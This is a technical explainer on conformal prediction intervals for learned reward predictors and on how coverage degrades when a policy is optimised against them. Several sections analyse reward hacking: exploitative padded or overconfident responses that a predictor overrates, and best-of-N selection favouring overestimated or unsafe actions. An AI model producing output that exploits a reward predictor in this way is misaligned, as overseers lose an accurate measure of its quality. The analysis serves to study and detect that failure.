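# Conformal prediction intervals for learned rewards when the policy changes

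## What does a conformal interval around a predicted reward guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an interval around a model's prediction. The user chooses how often the interval may miss, for example one time in ten, and the method sets the width from the model's errors on examples outside its training data. If the new example comes from the same source as those examples, the interval contains the true outcome with at least 90% probability, whatever the model or the distribution of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) dates the earliest versions to 1998 and 1999, and split conformal prediction, now the most widely used variant, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

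In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent or language model uses to choose its actions or responses. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward. Many tasks have no formula for the reward, so an expert rates some examples of behaviour, and a model called a reward predictor learns to estimate how the expert would rate others. Expert time is expensive, so the ratings are usually few and the estimates rough.

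For example, a robot might complete 5,080 episodes, each a full attempt at some task, under a single policy (the behaviour policy). An engineer draws 80 of them at random, and an expert labels each with a rating from 0 to 10. A reward predictor learns from 30 of the labelled episodes and scores the 5,000 unlabelled ones. The engineer uses the other 50 labelled episodes, the calibration set, to estimate how large the predictor's errors tend to be.

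### Split conformal prediction

Write x for an episode, y for its label, f(x) for the predicted reward and α (alpha) for the miscoverage level, the share of labels that may fall outside the interval. The recipe in Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, comes down to four steps:

1. Fit f on the training episodes and keep n other labelled episodes out of the fitting.
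2. Compute a nonconformity score for each held-out episode, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the label. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For a new episode, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With n = 50 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 45.9, so k = 46. Suppose the 46th smallest error is 1.8 points. A new episode with a predicted reward of 6.4 then gets the interval from 4.6 to 8.2. The interval is continuous, but ratings are often whole numbers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade images and text, also deals with this mismatch. Here the only whole-number ratings in the interval are 5, 6, 7 and 8, so dropping the fractions at either end loses no coverage.

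The recipe has a minimum sample size. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score, so q must be infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the condition for a finite bound as n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 9 cases at α = 0.1, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01. With exactly 9 cases at α = 0.1, q is the largest of the nine errors, so one badly predicted episode determines the width of every interval.

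The proof of coverage assumes only that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which is how the engineer picked the 80 episodes. Exchangeability would fail if the expert had instead rated the first 80 episodes of a long run during which the robot's joints wore down. It also generally fails if a different policy produces the new episodes.

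Take the 50 calibration episodes and one new episode. The fitting of f used none of them, so their 51 nonconformity scores are exchangeable as well. If no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. The new label lies inside the interval exactly when its score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new one, in other words when the new score has rank k or lower among all 51. Hence

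P(label inside interval) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, this is 46/51, or 90.2%. Ties can only raise the figure. Without ties, average coverage exceeds the target of 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

The argument does not depend on the quality of f. A predictor that outputs random numbers still gets 90% coverage, but its intervals are so wide that they are useless. The argument does require fitting and calibration to be strictly separate. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how easily a user can break this separation. Someone with two finished predictors compares their squared errors on the calibration set, keeps the better one and calibrates it on the same cases. Because the choice used the calibration cases but not the new case, it favours a predictor that happens to do well on the calibration cases, and the guarantee no longer holds. The engineer should compare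 candidate predictors on the 30 training episodes instead.

### One-sided and variable-width intervals

For many purposes an overestimated reward does more harm than an underestimated one. The signed error f(x) − y is large only when the predictor rates an episode too highly, and it can serve as the nonconformity score in place of the absolute error. The same ranks then give

P(y ≥ f(x) − q) ≥ 1 − α,

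and f(x) − q is a lower reward bound. If the 46th smallest signed error is 1.3 points, the episode with a predicted reward of 6.4 gets a lower bound of 5.1. This bound never lies below the lower end of the two-sided interval at the same α, because a signed error never exceeds the corresponding absolute error.

The symmetric interval controls only the total number of misses, and all of them could be overestimates. A user who wants to limit both overestimates and underestimates can calibrate each side separately at α/2. With 50 cases and 5% per side, k rises to 49, so the second-largest error in each direction sets the margin on that side.

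A more serious weakness of the plain method is its constant width. A routine success and a confusing near-fall get the same 3.6-point interval, even if the expert's ratings of near-falls vary far more. One remedy is to divide each absolute error by an estimate u(x) of how uncertain the prediction is, which yields the interval f(x) ± q·u(x). *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) proposes another that often works better. It replaces the single prediction with two curves, lo(x) and hi(x), which estimate, for instance, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the label given the episode. Each curve is fitted with an asymmetric loss function. For the 5% quantile, a prediction one point above the label adds 0.95 to the loss and a prediction one point below it adds 0.05, so the average loss is lowest where about 5% of labels fall below the curve.

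Fitted quantiles carry no guarantee by themselves, and Romano and colleagues saw neural networks produce bands that missed far too often. Calibration corrects them. The nonconformity score is

s = max{lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)},

which is the distance from the label to the band when the label lies outside, and negative when it lies inside. With q chosen as before, the interval runs from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q. A band that was too narrow gets a positive q and grows, and one that was too wide gets a negative q and shrinks. On simulated data whose noise varied from place to place, Romano and colleagues compared three kinds of 90% interval. The constant-width intervals had length 2.91, intervals scaled by estimated error averaged 2.86, and the quantile version averaged 1.99. All three covered about 91% of the test labels. The authors also proved a version that controls each tail separately, and its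 lower half is a lower reward bound with varying depth.

The correction q is the same for every episode, so all the variation in width comes from the fitted curves. When labels are scarce, these curves may make the intervals wide for the wrong episodes. Among 30 training episodes, for example, only one or two labels lie below the 5% quantile, which is little evidence for fitting a curve. Coverage still holds on average, but the width may not be a useful warning sign.

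Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the quantile approach to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward predictor fitted to human judgements. Their predictor outputs a series of quantiles for each response. The nonconformity score is the number of neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to reach the observed reward, starting from where the quantiles are closest together. Their coverage proof uses the same rank argument, which assumes that the calibration cases and the new response are exchangeable.

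### What counts as a label

The coverage guarantee applies to y, the number the expert writes down, including whatever is arbitrary in it. It does not extend to the expected reward, which is the average rating the expert would give to episodes like this one. An interval that covers y at the stated rate can be wider than it needs to be to contain the expected reward, or can exclude the expected reward entirely. If the expert's ratings scatter normally around the expected reward with a standard deviation of one point, even a perfect predictor needs a margin of about 1.64 points for 90% coverage, and more training data does not reduce it. If the expert instead gives a zero to 95 of every 100 episodes of some kind and a ten to the other five, the expected reward is 0.5, but an interval from 0 to 0.2 contains 95% of the ratings and excludes the expected reward.

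Policy training usually aims at expected reward, but no informative interval for that quantity exists without assumptions about the distribution, as Lei and Wasserman (2012) point out in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists later impossibility proofs for the conditional mean and median. When labels are unbounded, a very rare, enormous label can move the mean arbitrarily far without appearing among 50 observations.

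When several people rate each case, what the interval covers also depends on how the label is defined. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the average of three human ratings as the label in its experiments with language models that grade summaries. Intervals calibrated on such averages cover the average of three ratings for a new case. A single rater's score varies more and may fall outside the interval more often. If all the raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries, the intervals cover the biased average.

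Pairwise preferences, the commonest form of human feedback for language models, supply no label at all in this sense. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability of choosing response A over response B to

1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. Only the difference enters. Adding five points to every response to a prompt leaves all the choices exactly as likely as before, so the data cannot say whether a predicted reward of 6.4 is too high, and there is no y from which to compute an error. Pan and colleagues calibrate on observed numerical rewards for this reason, although reward models normally learn from pairs. Nor does accuracy on pairs stand in for accurate numbers: *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* describes AI judges that order answers well while their absolute scores remain unreliable.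 Conformal prediction can still produce a set of plausible winners for each pair, but that set covers a choice and puts no bounds on a reward.

### What counts as a case

Steps from the same episode should not be counted as separate calibration cases, even when there are hundreds of them. They share a starting position, a sequence of actions and often a single rating, so their errors are correlated. Swapping one of them with a step from a new episode changes the joint distribution, which violates exchangeability.

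In an extreme case, the prediction error is the same at every step of an episode, and the calibration set holds five episodes of 200 steps each. A user who counts each of the 1,000 steps as a separate case sets the 90% interval from the 901st smallest error, which is the error of the worst of the five episodes. A new episode has a one-in-six chance of a larger error, so coverage is 83% instead of 90%. If each episode counts as one case, five are too few for a finite interval at this level. Longer episodes do not help, because they only add copies of the same five errors.

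Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat complete, independent runs of a robot as the calibration cases. If the expert does rate separate steps, the engineer can use the largest step error in each episode as that episode's only score. The resulting margin then holds for all rated steps of a new episode at once with probability 1 − α. The survey takes the same approach in a navigation example, where the larger of two sensor errors is used as a single score. For language models, each prompt is one calibration case when the calibration set contains several responses per prompt.

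### Coverage on average and coverage from one calibration set

The 90% in the theorem is marginal coverage, an average over new episodes and over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. In practice, the engineer draws one calibration set and uses the resulting q in all 5,000 intervals. If the 50 calibration episodes happened to be easy to predict, q is too small, so all the intervals are too narrow and too many of them miss.

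The size of the effect depends only on n and α. For a fixed q, coverage is the probability that a new score is at most q. If the scores have no ties and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 50 cases at α = 0.1, this is Beta(46, 5), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The engineer's intervals have a 43% chance of covering less than 90% of new labels, an 11% chance of covering less than 85%, and about a 2% chance of covering less than 80%. Over 5,000 episodes, the expected number of misses is 490, with a standard deviation of about 200.

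With nine calibration cases, the minimum, the standard deviation of coverage is 9 percentage points. With 1,000 it is about 1 point, and coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibration sets of about that size. Few projects that depend on an expert watching whole episodes can collect that many cases.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gave a stronger guarantee. The user picks a second probability δ and requires that the calibration set give coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at the stricter level α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For α = δ = 0.1, this level is positive only when n exceeds 115, so the formula is no use with 50 calibration points. Vovk's exact binomial version works much better for small samples. If the engineer takes the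 49th smallest of 50 errors instead of the 46th, the intervals cover at least 90% of new labels for about 97% of possible calibration sets, but the margin then depends on the second-largest error.

Split conformal prediction usually has coverage close to the target level for an individual data set, which the marginal guarantee alone would not ensure. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes the worst case that a 90% marginal guarantee permits, in which a method covers every outcome for 90% of data sets and none for the other 10%. Full conformal prediction needs fewer labels because it refits the predictor for every candidate value of y instead of splitting the data, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it can come close to this worst case when the score is badly chosen.

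### Coverage for a particular case

Neither guarantee so far concerns any particular kind of episode. Suppose that 90% of episodes are routine, 10% are near-falls, and the intervals always contain the label for the routine ones and never for the near-falls. Marginal coverage is 90%, as promised, and the intervals are worthless exactly where a wrong reward would matter. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring

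P(label inside interval | x) ≥ 1 − α

for every single episode x, or at least for all but a set of probability zero.

When the cases fall into a few known groups, the engineer can get coverage within each group by calibrating it separately. Each group then needs at least nine calibration cases. A random calibration set of 50 contains five near-falls on average and fewer than nine 94% of the time, so the interval for near-falls would usually be infinite. Labelling more of the rare cases solves this problem if someone knows in advance which kinds matter.

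No method can guarantee coverage for every individual x with intervals of useful length when x varies continuously, as camera images and joint positions do. Vovk proved that if a method has conditional coverage for all distributions, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every x that has zero probability of recurring exactly. Lei and Wasserman proved a closely related result, that the length must be unbounded in every neighbourhood of such a point. The theorems apply to every distribution with such points, including smooth and simple ones, so a method cannot provide the guarantee by giving sensible intervals for easy problems and infinite ones only for hard problems.

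The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a short proof. Let x be an episode and y any label. Suppose the true distribution is altered slightly so that the data source returns exactly this pair with a tiny probability ε. Under the altered distribution, y is the only label x has, so a method with conditional coverage must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n cases contains this pair with probability at most nε, so for small enough ε the method almost always receives the same data as before. It must therefore include y under the original distribution too. Since y was arbitrary, the set must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α. A method that ignored the data and reported the whole number line with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

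One might hope to rescue something by giving up on single episodes and asking for 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. There is a crude way to get this. If the overall miss rate is at most αδ, then even if all the misses land in one group of size δ, the rate within it is at most α. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved that, when x varies continuously, essentially nothing better exists. Write L(p) for the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage p when the distribution is known. Any method with the group guarantee has an expected length of at least the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of

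(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

The factor c allows for methods that sometimes return an empty set. At c = 1, the expression equals L(1 − αδ), the length of the crude solution. For groups of at least 10% at α = 0.1, the crude solution uses intervals with 99% marginal coverage. The engineer's 50 calibration cases are too few for this, because split conformal prediction needs at least 99 to produce such intervals.

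The demand is so hard to meet because "every" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated episodes. Barber and colleagues show that informative intervals become possible again for a restricted family of groups, such as all episodes within some distance of a given one, if the family is simple enough relative to the number of calibration cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further compromises, including coverage within each class of label and a condition under which the misses balance out when weighted by a chosen function of x. The alternative is to assume something about the distribution. Pan and colleagues obtain conditional coverage for their language-model rewards as the amount of calibration data grows without limit, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the fitted quantiles converge to the true ones, and the rewards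 for each response cluster around a single peak. Having a calibration set doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and 50 labels are too few to check them.

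## Why does coverage fail when the policy changes?

The coverage proof assumes that a new episode comes from the same distribution as the calibration episodes. This assumption can fail in two ways when an engineer trains a policy on predicted rewards. First, the expert may label episodes that differ from the unlabelled ones, even though a single policy produced both. Second, training produces a new policy, whose episodes differ from all the earlier ones.

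### From labelled to unlabelled episodes

The engineer in the robot example drew the labelled episodes at random from the pool. Experts who choose which episodes to label may instead start with the shortest recordings or skip those with a poor camera view. Suppose near-falls make up 10% of the pool and the expert skips all of them. The intervals then cover 90% of the labels for routine episodes. If they cover only 60% of the labels for near-falls, coverage over the whole pool is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, or 87%.

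Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) measured a larger loss of coverage with election data in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They predicted how the Democratic vote in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. Counties don't report results in random order on election night, partly because they are in different time zones. To imitate this, they used the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as labelled cases and the other 1,957 as new ones. Conformal intervals with a 90% target contained only 74.3% of the new results, and a version based on quantile regression contained 78.2%.

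If the expert selects episodes by what the recording shows, the labels for any given recording still follow the same distribution. Selecting by the label itself does more harm because it also distorts the relation between input and label. For example, when chatbot users rate only the responses they loved or hated, the collected ratings for a response differ from those that all its readers would have given.

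### From the behaviour policy to the target policy

An episode x is a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. Under a policy π, its probability is

P(x) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …,

and the expert then gives it the label y with probability p(y | x). Training changes only the factors π. The starting positions, the physics and the expert's standards stay as they were. An expert who gives a spilled cup a 3 does so whichever policy spilled it, but the new policy may spill more cups, and may carry them through positions that the old one never reached. Statisticians call such a change covariate shift: the distribution of x moves while the distribution of y given x stays fixed.

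For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the starting state and the response to the actions. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, train a language model on conformal reward intervals when both prompts and responses shift. Their labels cover mathematics problems, while the unlabelled prompts come from MMLU-Pro, a test that spans many subjects. The responses also drift away from the calibration responses as the policy learns. Lee and colleagues point out that the interval method of Pan and colleagues does not explicitly correct for such drift.

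The relation between case and label stays fixed only if x includes everything that affects the rating. Suppose the reward predictor receives a summary that records whether the cup reached the shelf, but not whether it cracked. The old policy cracked 2% of the cups, and the new one cracks 40% because it has learned to throw them. The average label for "cup on shelf" drops, although the expert's standards have not changed. Lee and colleagues face this risk because they reduce each response to a few attributes that an AI judge extracts. They have to assume that responses with the same attributes keep roughly the same distribution of labels throughout training.

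### How far coverage can fall

When the distribution of cases changes, coverage falls by at most d, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short derivation of this bound.

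For a fixed calibration set, and so a fixed margin q, coverage is the probability of a single event: a nonconformity score of at most q. That probability differs by at most d between old and new cases. The same limit holds after averaging over all possible calibration sets, and average coverage on old cases is at least 1 − α. Hence, for a new case,

P(label inside interval) ≥ 1 − α − d.

The argument holds only if the calibration cases were not used in producing the new policy. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) requires the same condition for its version of the bound, which applies to models whose deployment changes the data they receive.

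If the label distribution given x stays fixed, d depends only on how the distribution of episodes changes. This is because the change in the probability of a pair (x, y) is the change in the probability of x multiplied by p(y | x), and p(y | x) sums to 1 over all labels. An engineer who knows both policies' action probabilities could therefore estimate d without new labels.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general form of the inequality, in which the average of any quantity between A and B changes by at most (B − A)d. On the ten-point rating scale, for example, the average size of the predictor's overestimates can rise by up to one point if d is 0.1.

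The bound becomes useless for long episodes. Suppose the new policy has a 2% chance at each of 100 steps of taking an action that the old one would never take. Then 87% of its episodes contain at least one such action, so d is 0.87 and the bound guarantees only 3% coverage for intervals with a 90% target.

Coverage can fall by far less than the bound, because it depends only on the nonconformity scores. When the new policy takes the robot through a different room, every camera image changes and d is 1, but coverage stays at 90% if the predictor's errors have the same distribution in both rooms. The bound also holds if d is measured between the old and new scores instead of between the old and new episodes. That distance is never larger and often much smaller, but measuring it requires expert labels for the new episodes.

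Barber and colleagues proved a related result that makes no assumption about how the cases arise. List the scores of the n calibration cases and the new case, swap the i-th calibration case with the new one, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the list before and after the swap. Then coverage is at least

1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

With exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the cases are independent and case i lies at distance d from the new one, dᵢ is at most 2d − d². When all calibration cases come from one distribution, the theorem's bound on the loss can therefore be almost twice as large as the simpler bound. Unlike the simpler bound, though, the theorem allows the calibration cases to come from different distributions. Suppose 30 of the engineer's 50 calibration episodes come from an early version of the policy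 at distance 0.05 from the current one, and 20 come from a later version at distance 0.02. The theorem then limits the loss to 7.3 percentage points.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compares measured coverage with the total variation bound when the prompts change. The method uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each training problem, and coverage means that the correct answer scores within the threshold. The thresholds were calibrated on grade-school mathematics with an 88% target, and measured coverage was 87.9% on new problems of the same kind. Coverage fell to 83.6% on algebra problems (estimated total variation distance 0.06), 76.8% on a broader set of harder mathematics problems (0.15) and 70.4% on graduate-level science questions (0.29).

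The losses were thus between 60% and 74% of the estimated distances. Those distances were estimated from a few features, such as how often the model solved the problems and how much their wording overlapped. Such estimates can understate the actual distance between the problems, so the figures illustrate the bound more than they test it.

### A mixture of ordinary and exploitative responses

Suppose a language model gives two kinds of response. Ordinary responses answer the question, and the reward predictor is fairly accurate on them. Exploitative responses get a high predicted reward for something the expert does not value, such as padding or a confident tone. With the margin q from calibration, the intervals contain the expert's label for 92% of ordinary responses and 52% of exploitative ones.

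Under the behaviour policy, 5% of responses are exploitative. The intervals cover 52% of these and 92% of the rest, so overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%, which is the target. Training then raises the exploitative share to 50%, and coverage falls to 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 52% = 72%. The predictor, the margin and the expert do not change. The intervals are also no wider, so the user cannot tell by looking at them that they now miss almost three times as often.

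If the responses within each kind stay the same, the distance between the two mixtures is 0.45, so the bound would allow coverage as low as 45%. The actual loss is the change in the share of exploitative responses times the gap between the two coverage rates, which is 0.45 × 40 points = 18 points. Coverage would fall by the full 45 points only if the intervals always contained the label for one kind of response and never for the other.

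The calibration data barely reveal the danger, because a set of 50 cases contains only two or three exploitative responses on average, and 8% of such sets contain none. Even with thousands of calibration cases, the method would set q to suit a population that is 95% ordinary.

### Why optimisation is worse than other shifts

Training on predicted rewards makes responses with high predictions more common. A prediction can be high because the response is good or because the predictor overestimates it, so training encourages overestimated responses as well as good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Other changes, such as a change in lighting or users, may or may not favour cases that the predictor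 gets wrong.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest form of optimisation to analyse. A fixed policy generates N candidate responses, the reward predictor scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The selection rule acts as a new policy, without any training.

Take 16 candidates that all deserve the same label, with independent prediction errors and no randomness in the expert's ratings. Each has a lower reward bound, f(x) − q, which exceeds the true label with probability 10%. Since the true rewards are equal, the candidate with the highest prediction is the one with the largest overestimate. Its bound holds only if all 16 bounds hold, which has probability 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%. The selected candidate therefore breaks its 90% lower bound with probability

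1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

With four candidates the figure is 34%, and with 64 it is 99.9%.

Selecting the response with the highest predicted reward lowers coverage nearly as much as any shift of the same total variation distance could. A single candidate's prediction lies below the u-quantile of all predictions with probability u, and the highest of 16 lies below it with probability u¹⁶. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest value of u − u¹⁶, which is 0.78. Under the total variation bound, coverage could therefore drop from 90% to as low as 12%, and it drops to 18.5%. Returning whichever of the 16 responses came first alphabetically would shift the distribution just as far, but coverage would stay at 90% as long as the errors were unrelated to alphabetical order.

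The selected candidate breaks its lower bound less often when the candidates' true rewards differ, because a high prediction is then partly a sign of high reward. If the true rewards and the prediction errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the candidate with the highest prediction out of 16 breaks its bound about 48% of the time. If the standard deviation of the true rewards is three times that of the errors, the figure is about 23%. Randomness in the expert's ratings also makes failures less frequent. It widens the margin q during calibration but doesn't affect which candidate is selected, because the predictor scores the candidates before the expert rates them. If the true rewards are equal and the rating noise is as large as the prediction error, the selected candidate again breaks its bound about 48% of the time.

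Selection can improve the responses even as coverage gets worse. When true rewards and errors vary equally, the response with the highest predicted reward out of 16 has a true reward 1.25 standard deviations above average. With 64 candidates, this advantage grows to about 1.7 standard deviations, but the lower bound fails more than two thirds of the time because the predicted reward rises faster than the true reward.

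Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, for bounded true rewards with independent errors, whether quality keeps improving as N grows depends on how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, the expected true reward never falls. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off. With still heavier tails, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good response, so the expected true reward eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen candidate. If the errors vary most for the worst responses, choosing the highest-scoring response can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

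Calibration data from the original policy include few of the high-scoring responses that are often selected under the new one. When the highest-scoring of 64 candidates is selected, it comes from the top 1% of the original policy's scores almost half the time. A set of 50 calibration responses contains, on average, only 0.5 responses from that top 1%, and 60% of such sets contain none.

### Measurements of best-of-N selection

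*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested action selection on a simulated robot. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences, and a second simulation scored them for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the scoring inaccurate, either by adding random errors of about 10 cm to objects' predicted positions or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They then rescored each selected action in an accurate simulation. The study covered 60 task cases, with ten repetitions for each setting.

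In a frying-pan placement task with errors in the object positions, the average predicted reward of the selected actions rose from 0.119 with 5 candidates to 0.196 with 75, while the accurate reward of the same actions fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The average overestimate grew from 0.115 to 0.197, so a safety margin that just offset it at 5 candidates would have been far too small at 75.

The researchers also looked for unsafe actions that the inaccurate simulation had scored as safe. They stored all 75 candidates at each decision, discarded those with a predicted safety violation and selected the best of the rest. In the accurate simulation, 95 of the selected actions violated a safety constraint when they considered only the first 5 candidates, and 161 did when they considered all 75. The discarding rule could not catch these actions because the scoring simulation had predicted no violation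 for any of them.

The frying-pan task is one of several that Khattar and colleagues picked out because the effect was strong there. Over all 60 cases and all three types of error, the share of episodes that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. Accurate scoring would have raised it to 49.8%. Selection still helped on average, but the errors removed about half the possible gain.

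*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 512 stored responses from each of three language models to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. As the number of candidate responses (N) grew, one reward model's score for the selected response kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

The same authors ran a simulation with known true rewards, errors in the predicted rewards, and a selection score that favoured rare, poor actions. The average predicted reward of the selected action was off by 0.049 with 8 candidates and by 0.369 with 256. None of the nominal 95% confidence intervals around these averages contained the true value. Unlike conformal intervals, these intervals accounted only for sampling variation and were less than 0.005 wide, so they would have missed even a small bias. It is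 more informative that the error grew with the number of candidates, though the size of that growth depends on the errors built into the simulation.

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using responses from four language models on five tasks. True quality rarely declined, and only in code generation. The data had 32 responses per prompt, so the results cannot rule out a decline with more responses.

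In a separate test with up to 256 candidate answers per problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when they scored answers alongside the questions. When the researchers hid the questions, one model did show a clear decline. On a set of harder mathematics problems, its share of correct answers was highest with 4 candidates and 6 percentage points lower with 256. None of these studies measured conformal coverage, and a reward model can keep choosing better answers while its predicted rewards become less accurate.

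### Shifts towards easier cases

Policy change can also push coverage above its target. A robot that has learned to walk steadily has fewer near-falls, and experts may agree less closely about those than about routine successes. If so, the calibration errors come from a harder mix of episodes than the new policy produces, and q is larger than it needs to be.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a simulated example. The labels follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 + x, so cases with a larger x are harder to predict. The calibration set has 500 cases with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the 2,000 test cases have mostly small values of x. Intervals calibrated on this set for 90% coverage extend 2.51 on either side of the prediction and cover 94.6% of the test labels. Calibrating on cases like the test cases gives 90% coverage with intervals that extend only 2.13 on either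 side. The original intervals are therefore 18% wider than needed for 90% coverage. A lower bound on reward that was too loose in the same way would undervalue good behaviour.

Barber and colleagues note that predicting whether coverage will rise or fall requires further assumptions about the shift. The two effects can also cancel. In the mixture example, suppose training raises coverage of ordinary responses from 92% to 97% by making them more uniform, and also raises the share of exploitative responses from 5% to 15%. Overall coverage is then 0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 52%, or about 90%. An audit of average coverage would show no problem, although three times as many responses now exploit the predictor and the intervals still miss the label for nearly half of them.

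## Can reweighting the calibration data restore coverage?

Old labels can still give valid intervals for a new policy if the user knows how much more or less often the new policy produces each kind of episode. The calibration should then give more weight to episodes that become more common and less to those that become rarer. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) added this weighting to conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* and proved that the coverage guarantee still holds, even with few calibration episodes.

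### Weighted conformal prediction

The weight of a case x is its likelihood ratio, w(x), which is the probability of x under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weighted method keeps the predictor and the nonconformity scores and changes only the choice of the margin q:

1. Give each calibration case its weight w(xᵢ) and the new case its own weight w(x).
2. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum, so that each case has a share and the shares add up to 1.
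3. Attach each calibration case's share to its score. The new case's score depends on its unknown label, so attach its share to infinity.
4. Add up the shares from the lowest score upwards, and take as q the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α.
5. Report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With equal weights every share is 1/(n + 1), and q is the same as in the ordinary method.

Suppose the robot's new policy moves faster and raises the share of near-falls from 10% to 20%, but episodes of each kind look the same as before. A near-fall has weight 2, and a routine episode has weight 0.8/0.9, about 0.89. The engineer's 50 calibration episodes include five near-falls, which have the five largest errors: 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.1 points. The ordinary method sets q to the 46th smallest error, 1.8. For a new routine episode, the weighted method gives each calibration near-fall a share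 of 3.9% and puts 1.7% at infinity. The shares above 2.4 add up to 9.6% and those above 2.1 to 13.5%, so q is 2.4. For a new near-fall, which has a larger weight, the method puts 3.8% at infinity, and q rises to 2.7.

The proof resembles the rank argument for the ordinary method. Suppose we know the calibration cases and the new one, but not which is new. Without a shift, each of the 51 cases is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the joint probability of the cases is the product of their probabilities under the behaviour policy times the weight of the new case. The product is the same whichever case is new, so each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The new score is therefore distributed like a random draw from the 51 scores with those probabilities, and it lies at or below their weighted 90% quantile with probability at least 90%. Replacing the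 new score with infinity when computing the quantile doesn't change whether the actual new score lies at or below it.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the property behind this argument weighted exchangeability. It holds when the joint density of the cases is a product of one weight function per case and a factor that does not depend on their order. Independent cases have this property if their distributions overlap, which here means that the behaviour policy could have produced every case that the target policy can produce. If the behaviour policy never throws a cup, an episode in which the target policy throws one has an infinite likelihood ratio, and no weighting of the old episodes can show how inaccurately the predictor rates throws.

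Weights on x also correct only the shift in x. The distribution of the expert's labels given x must stay the same, and the new policy must not depend on the calibration data, because that dependence would require different weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using a linear model to predict the sound level from five features. In each of 5,000 random splits, they used a quarter of the data for calibration and drew test cases with a known bias towards some feature values. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases on average. Weighted intervals that used the true likelihood ratios covered 90.8%.

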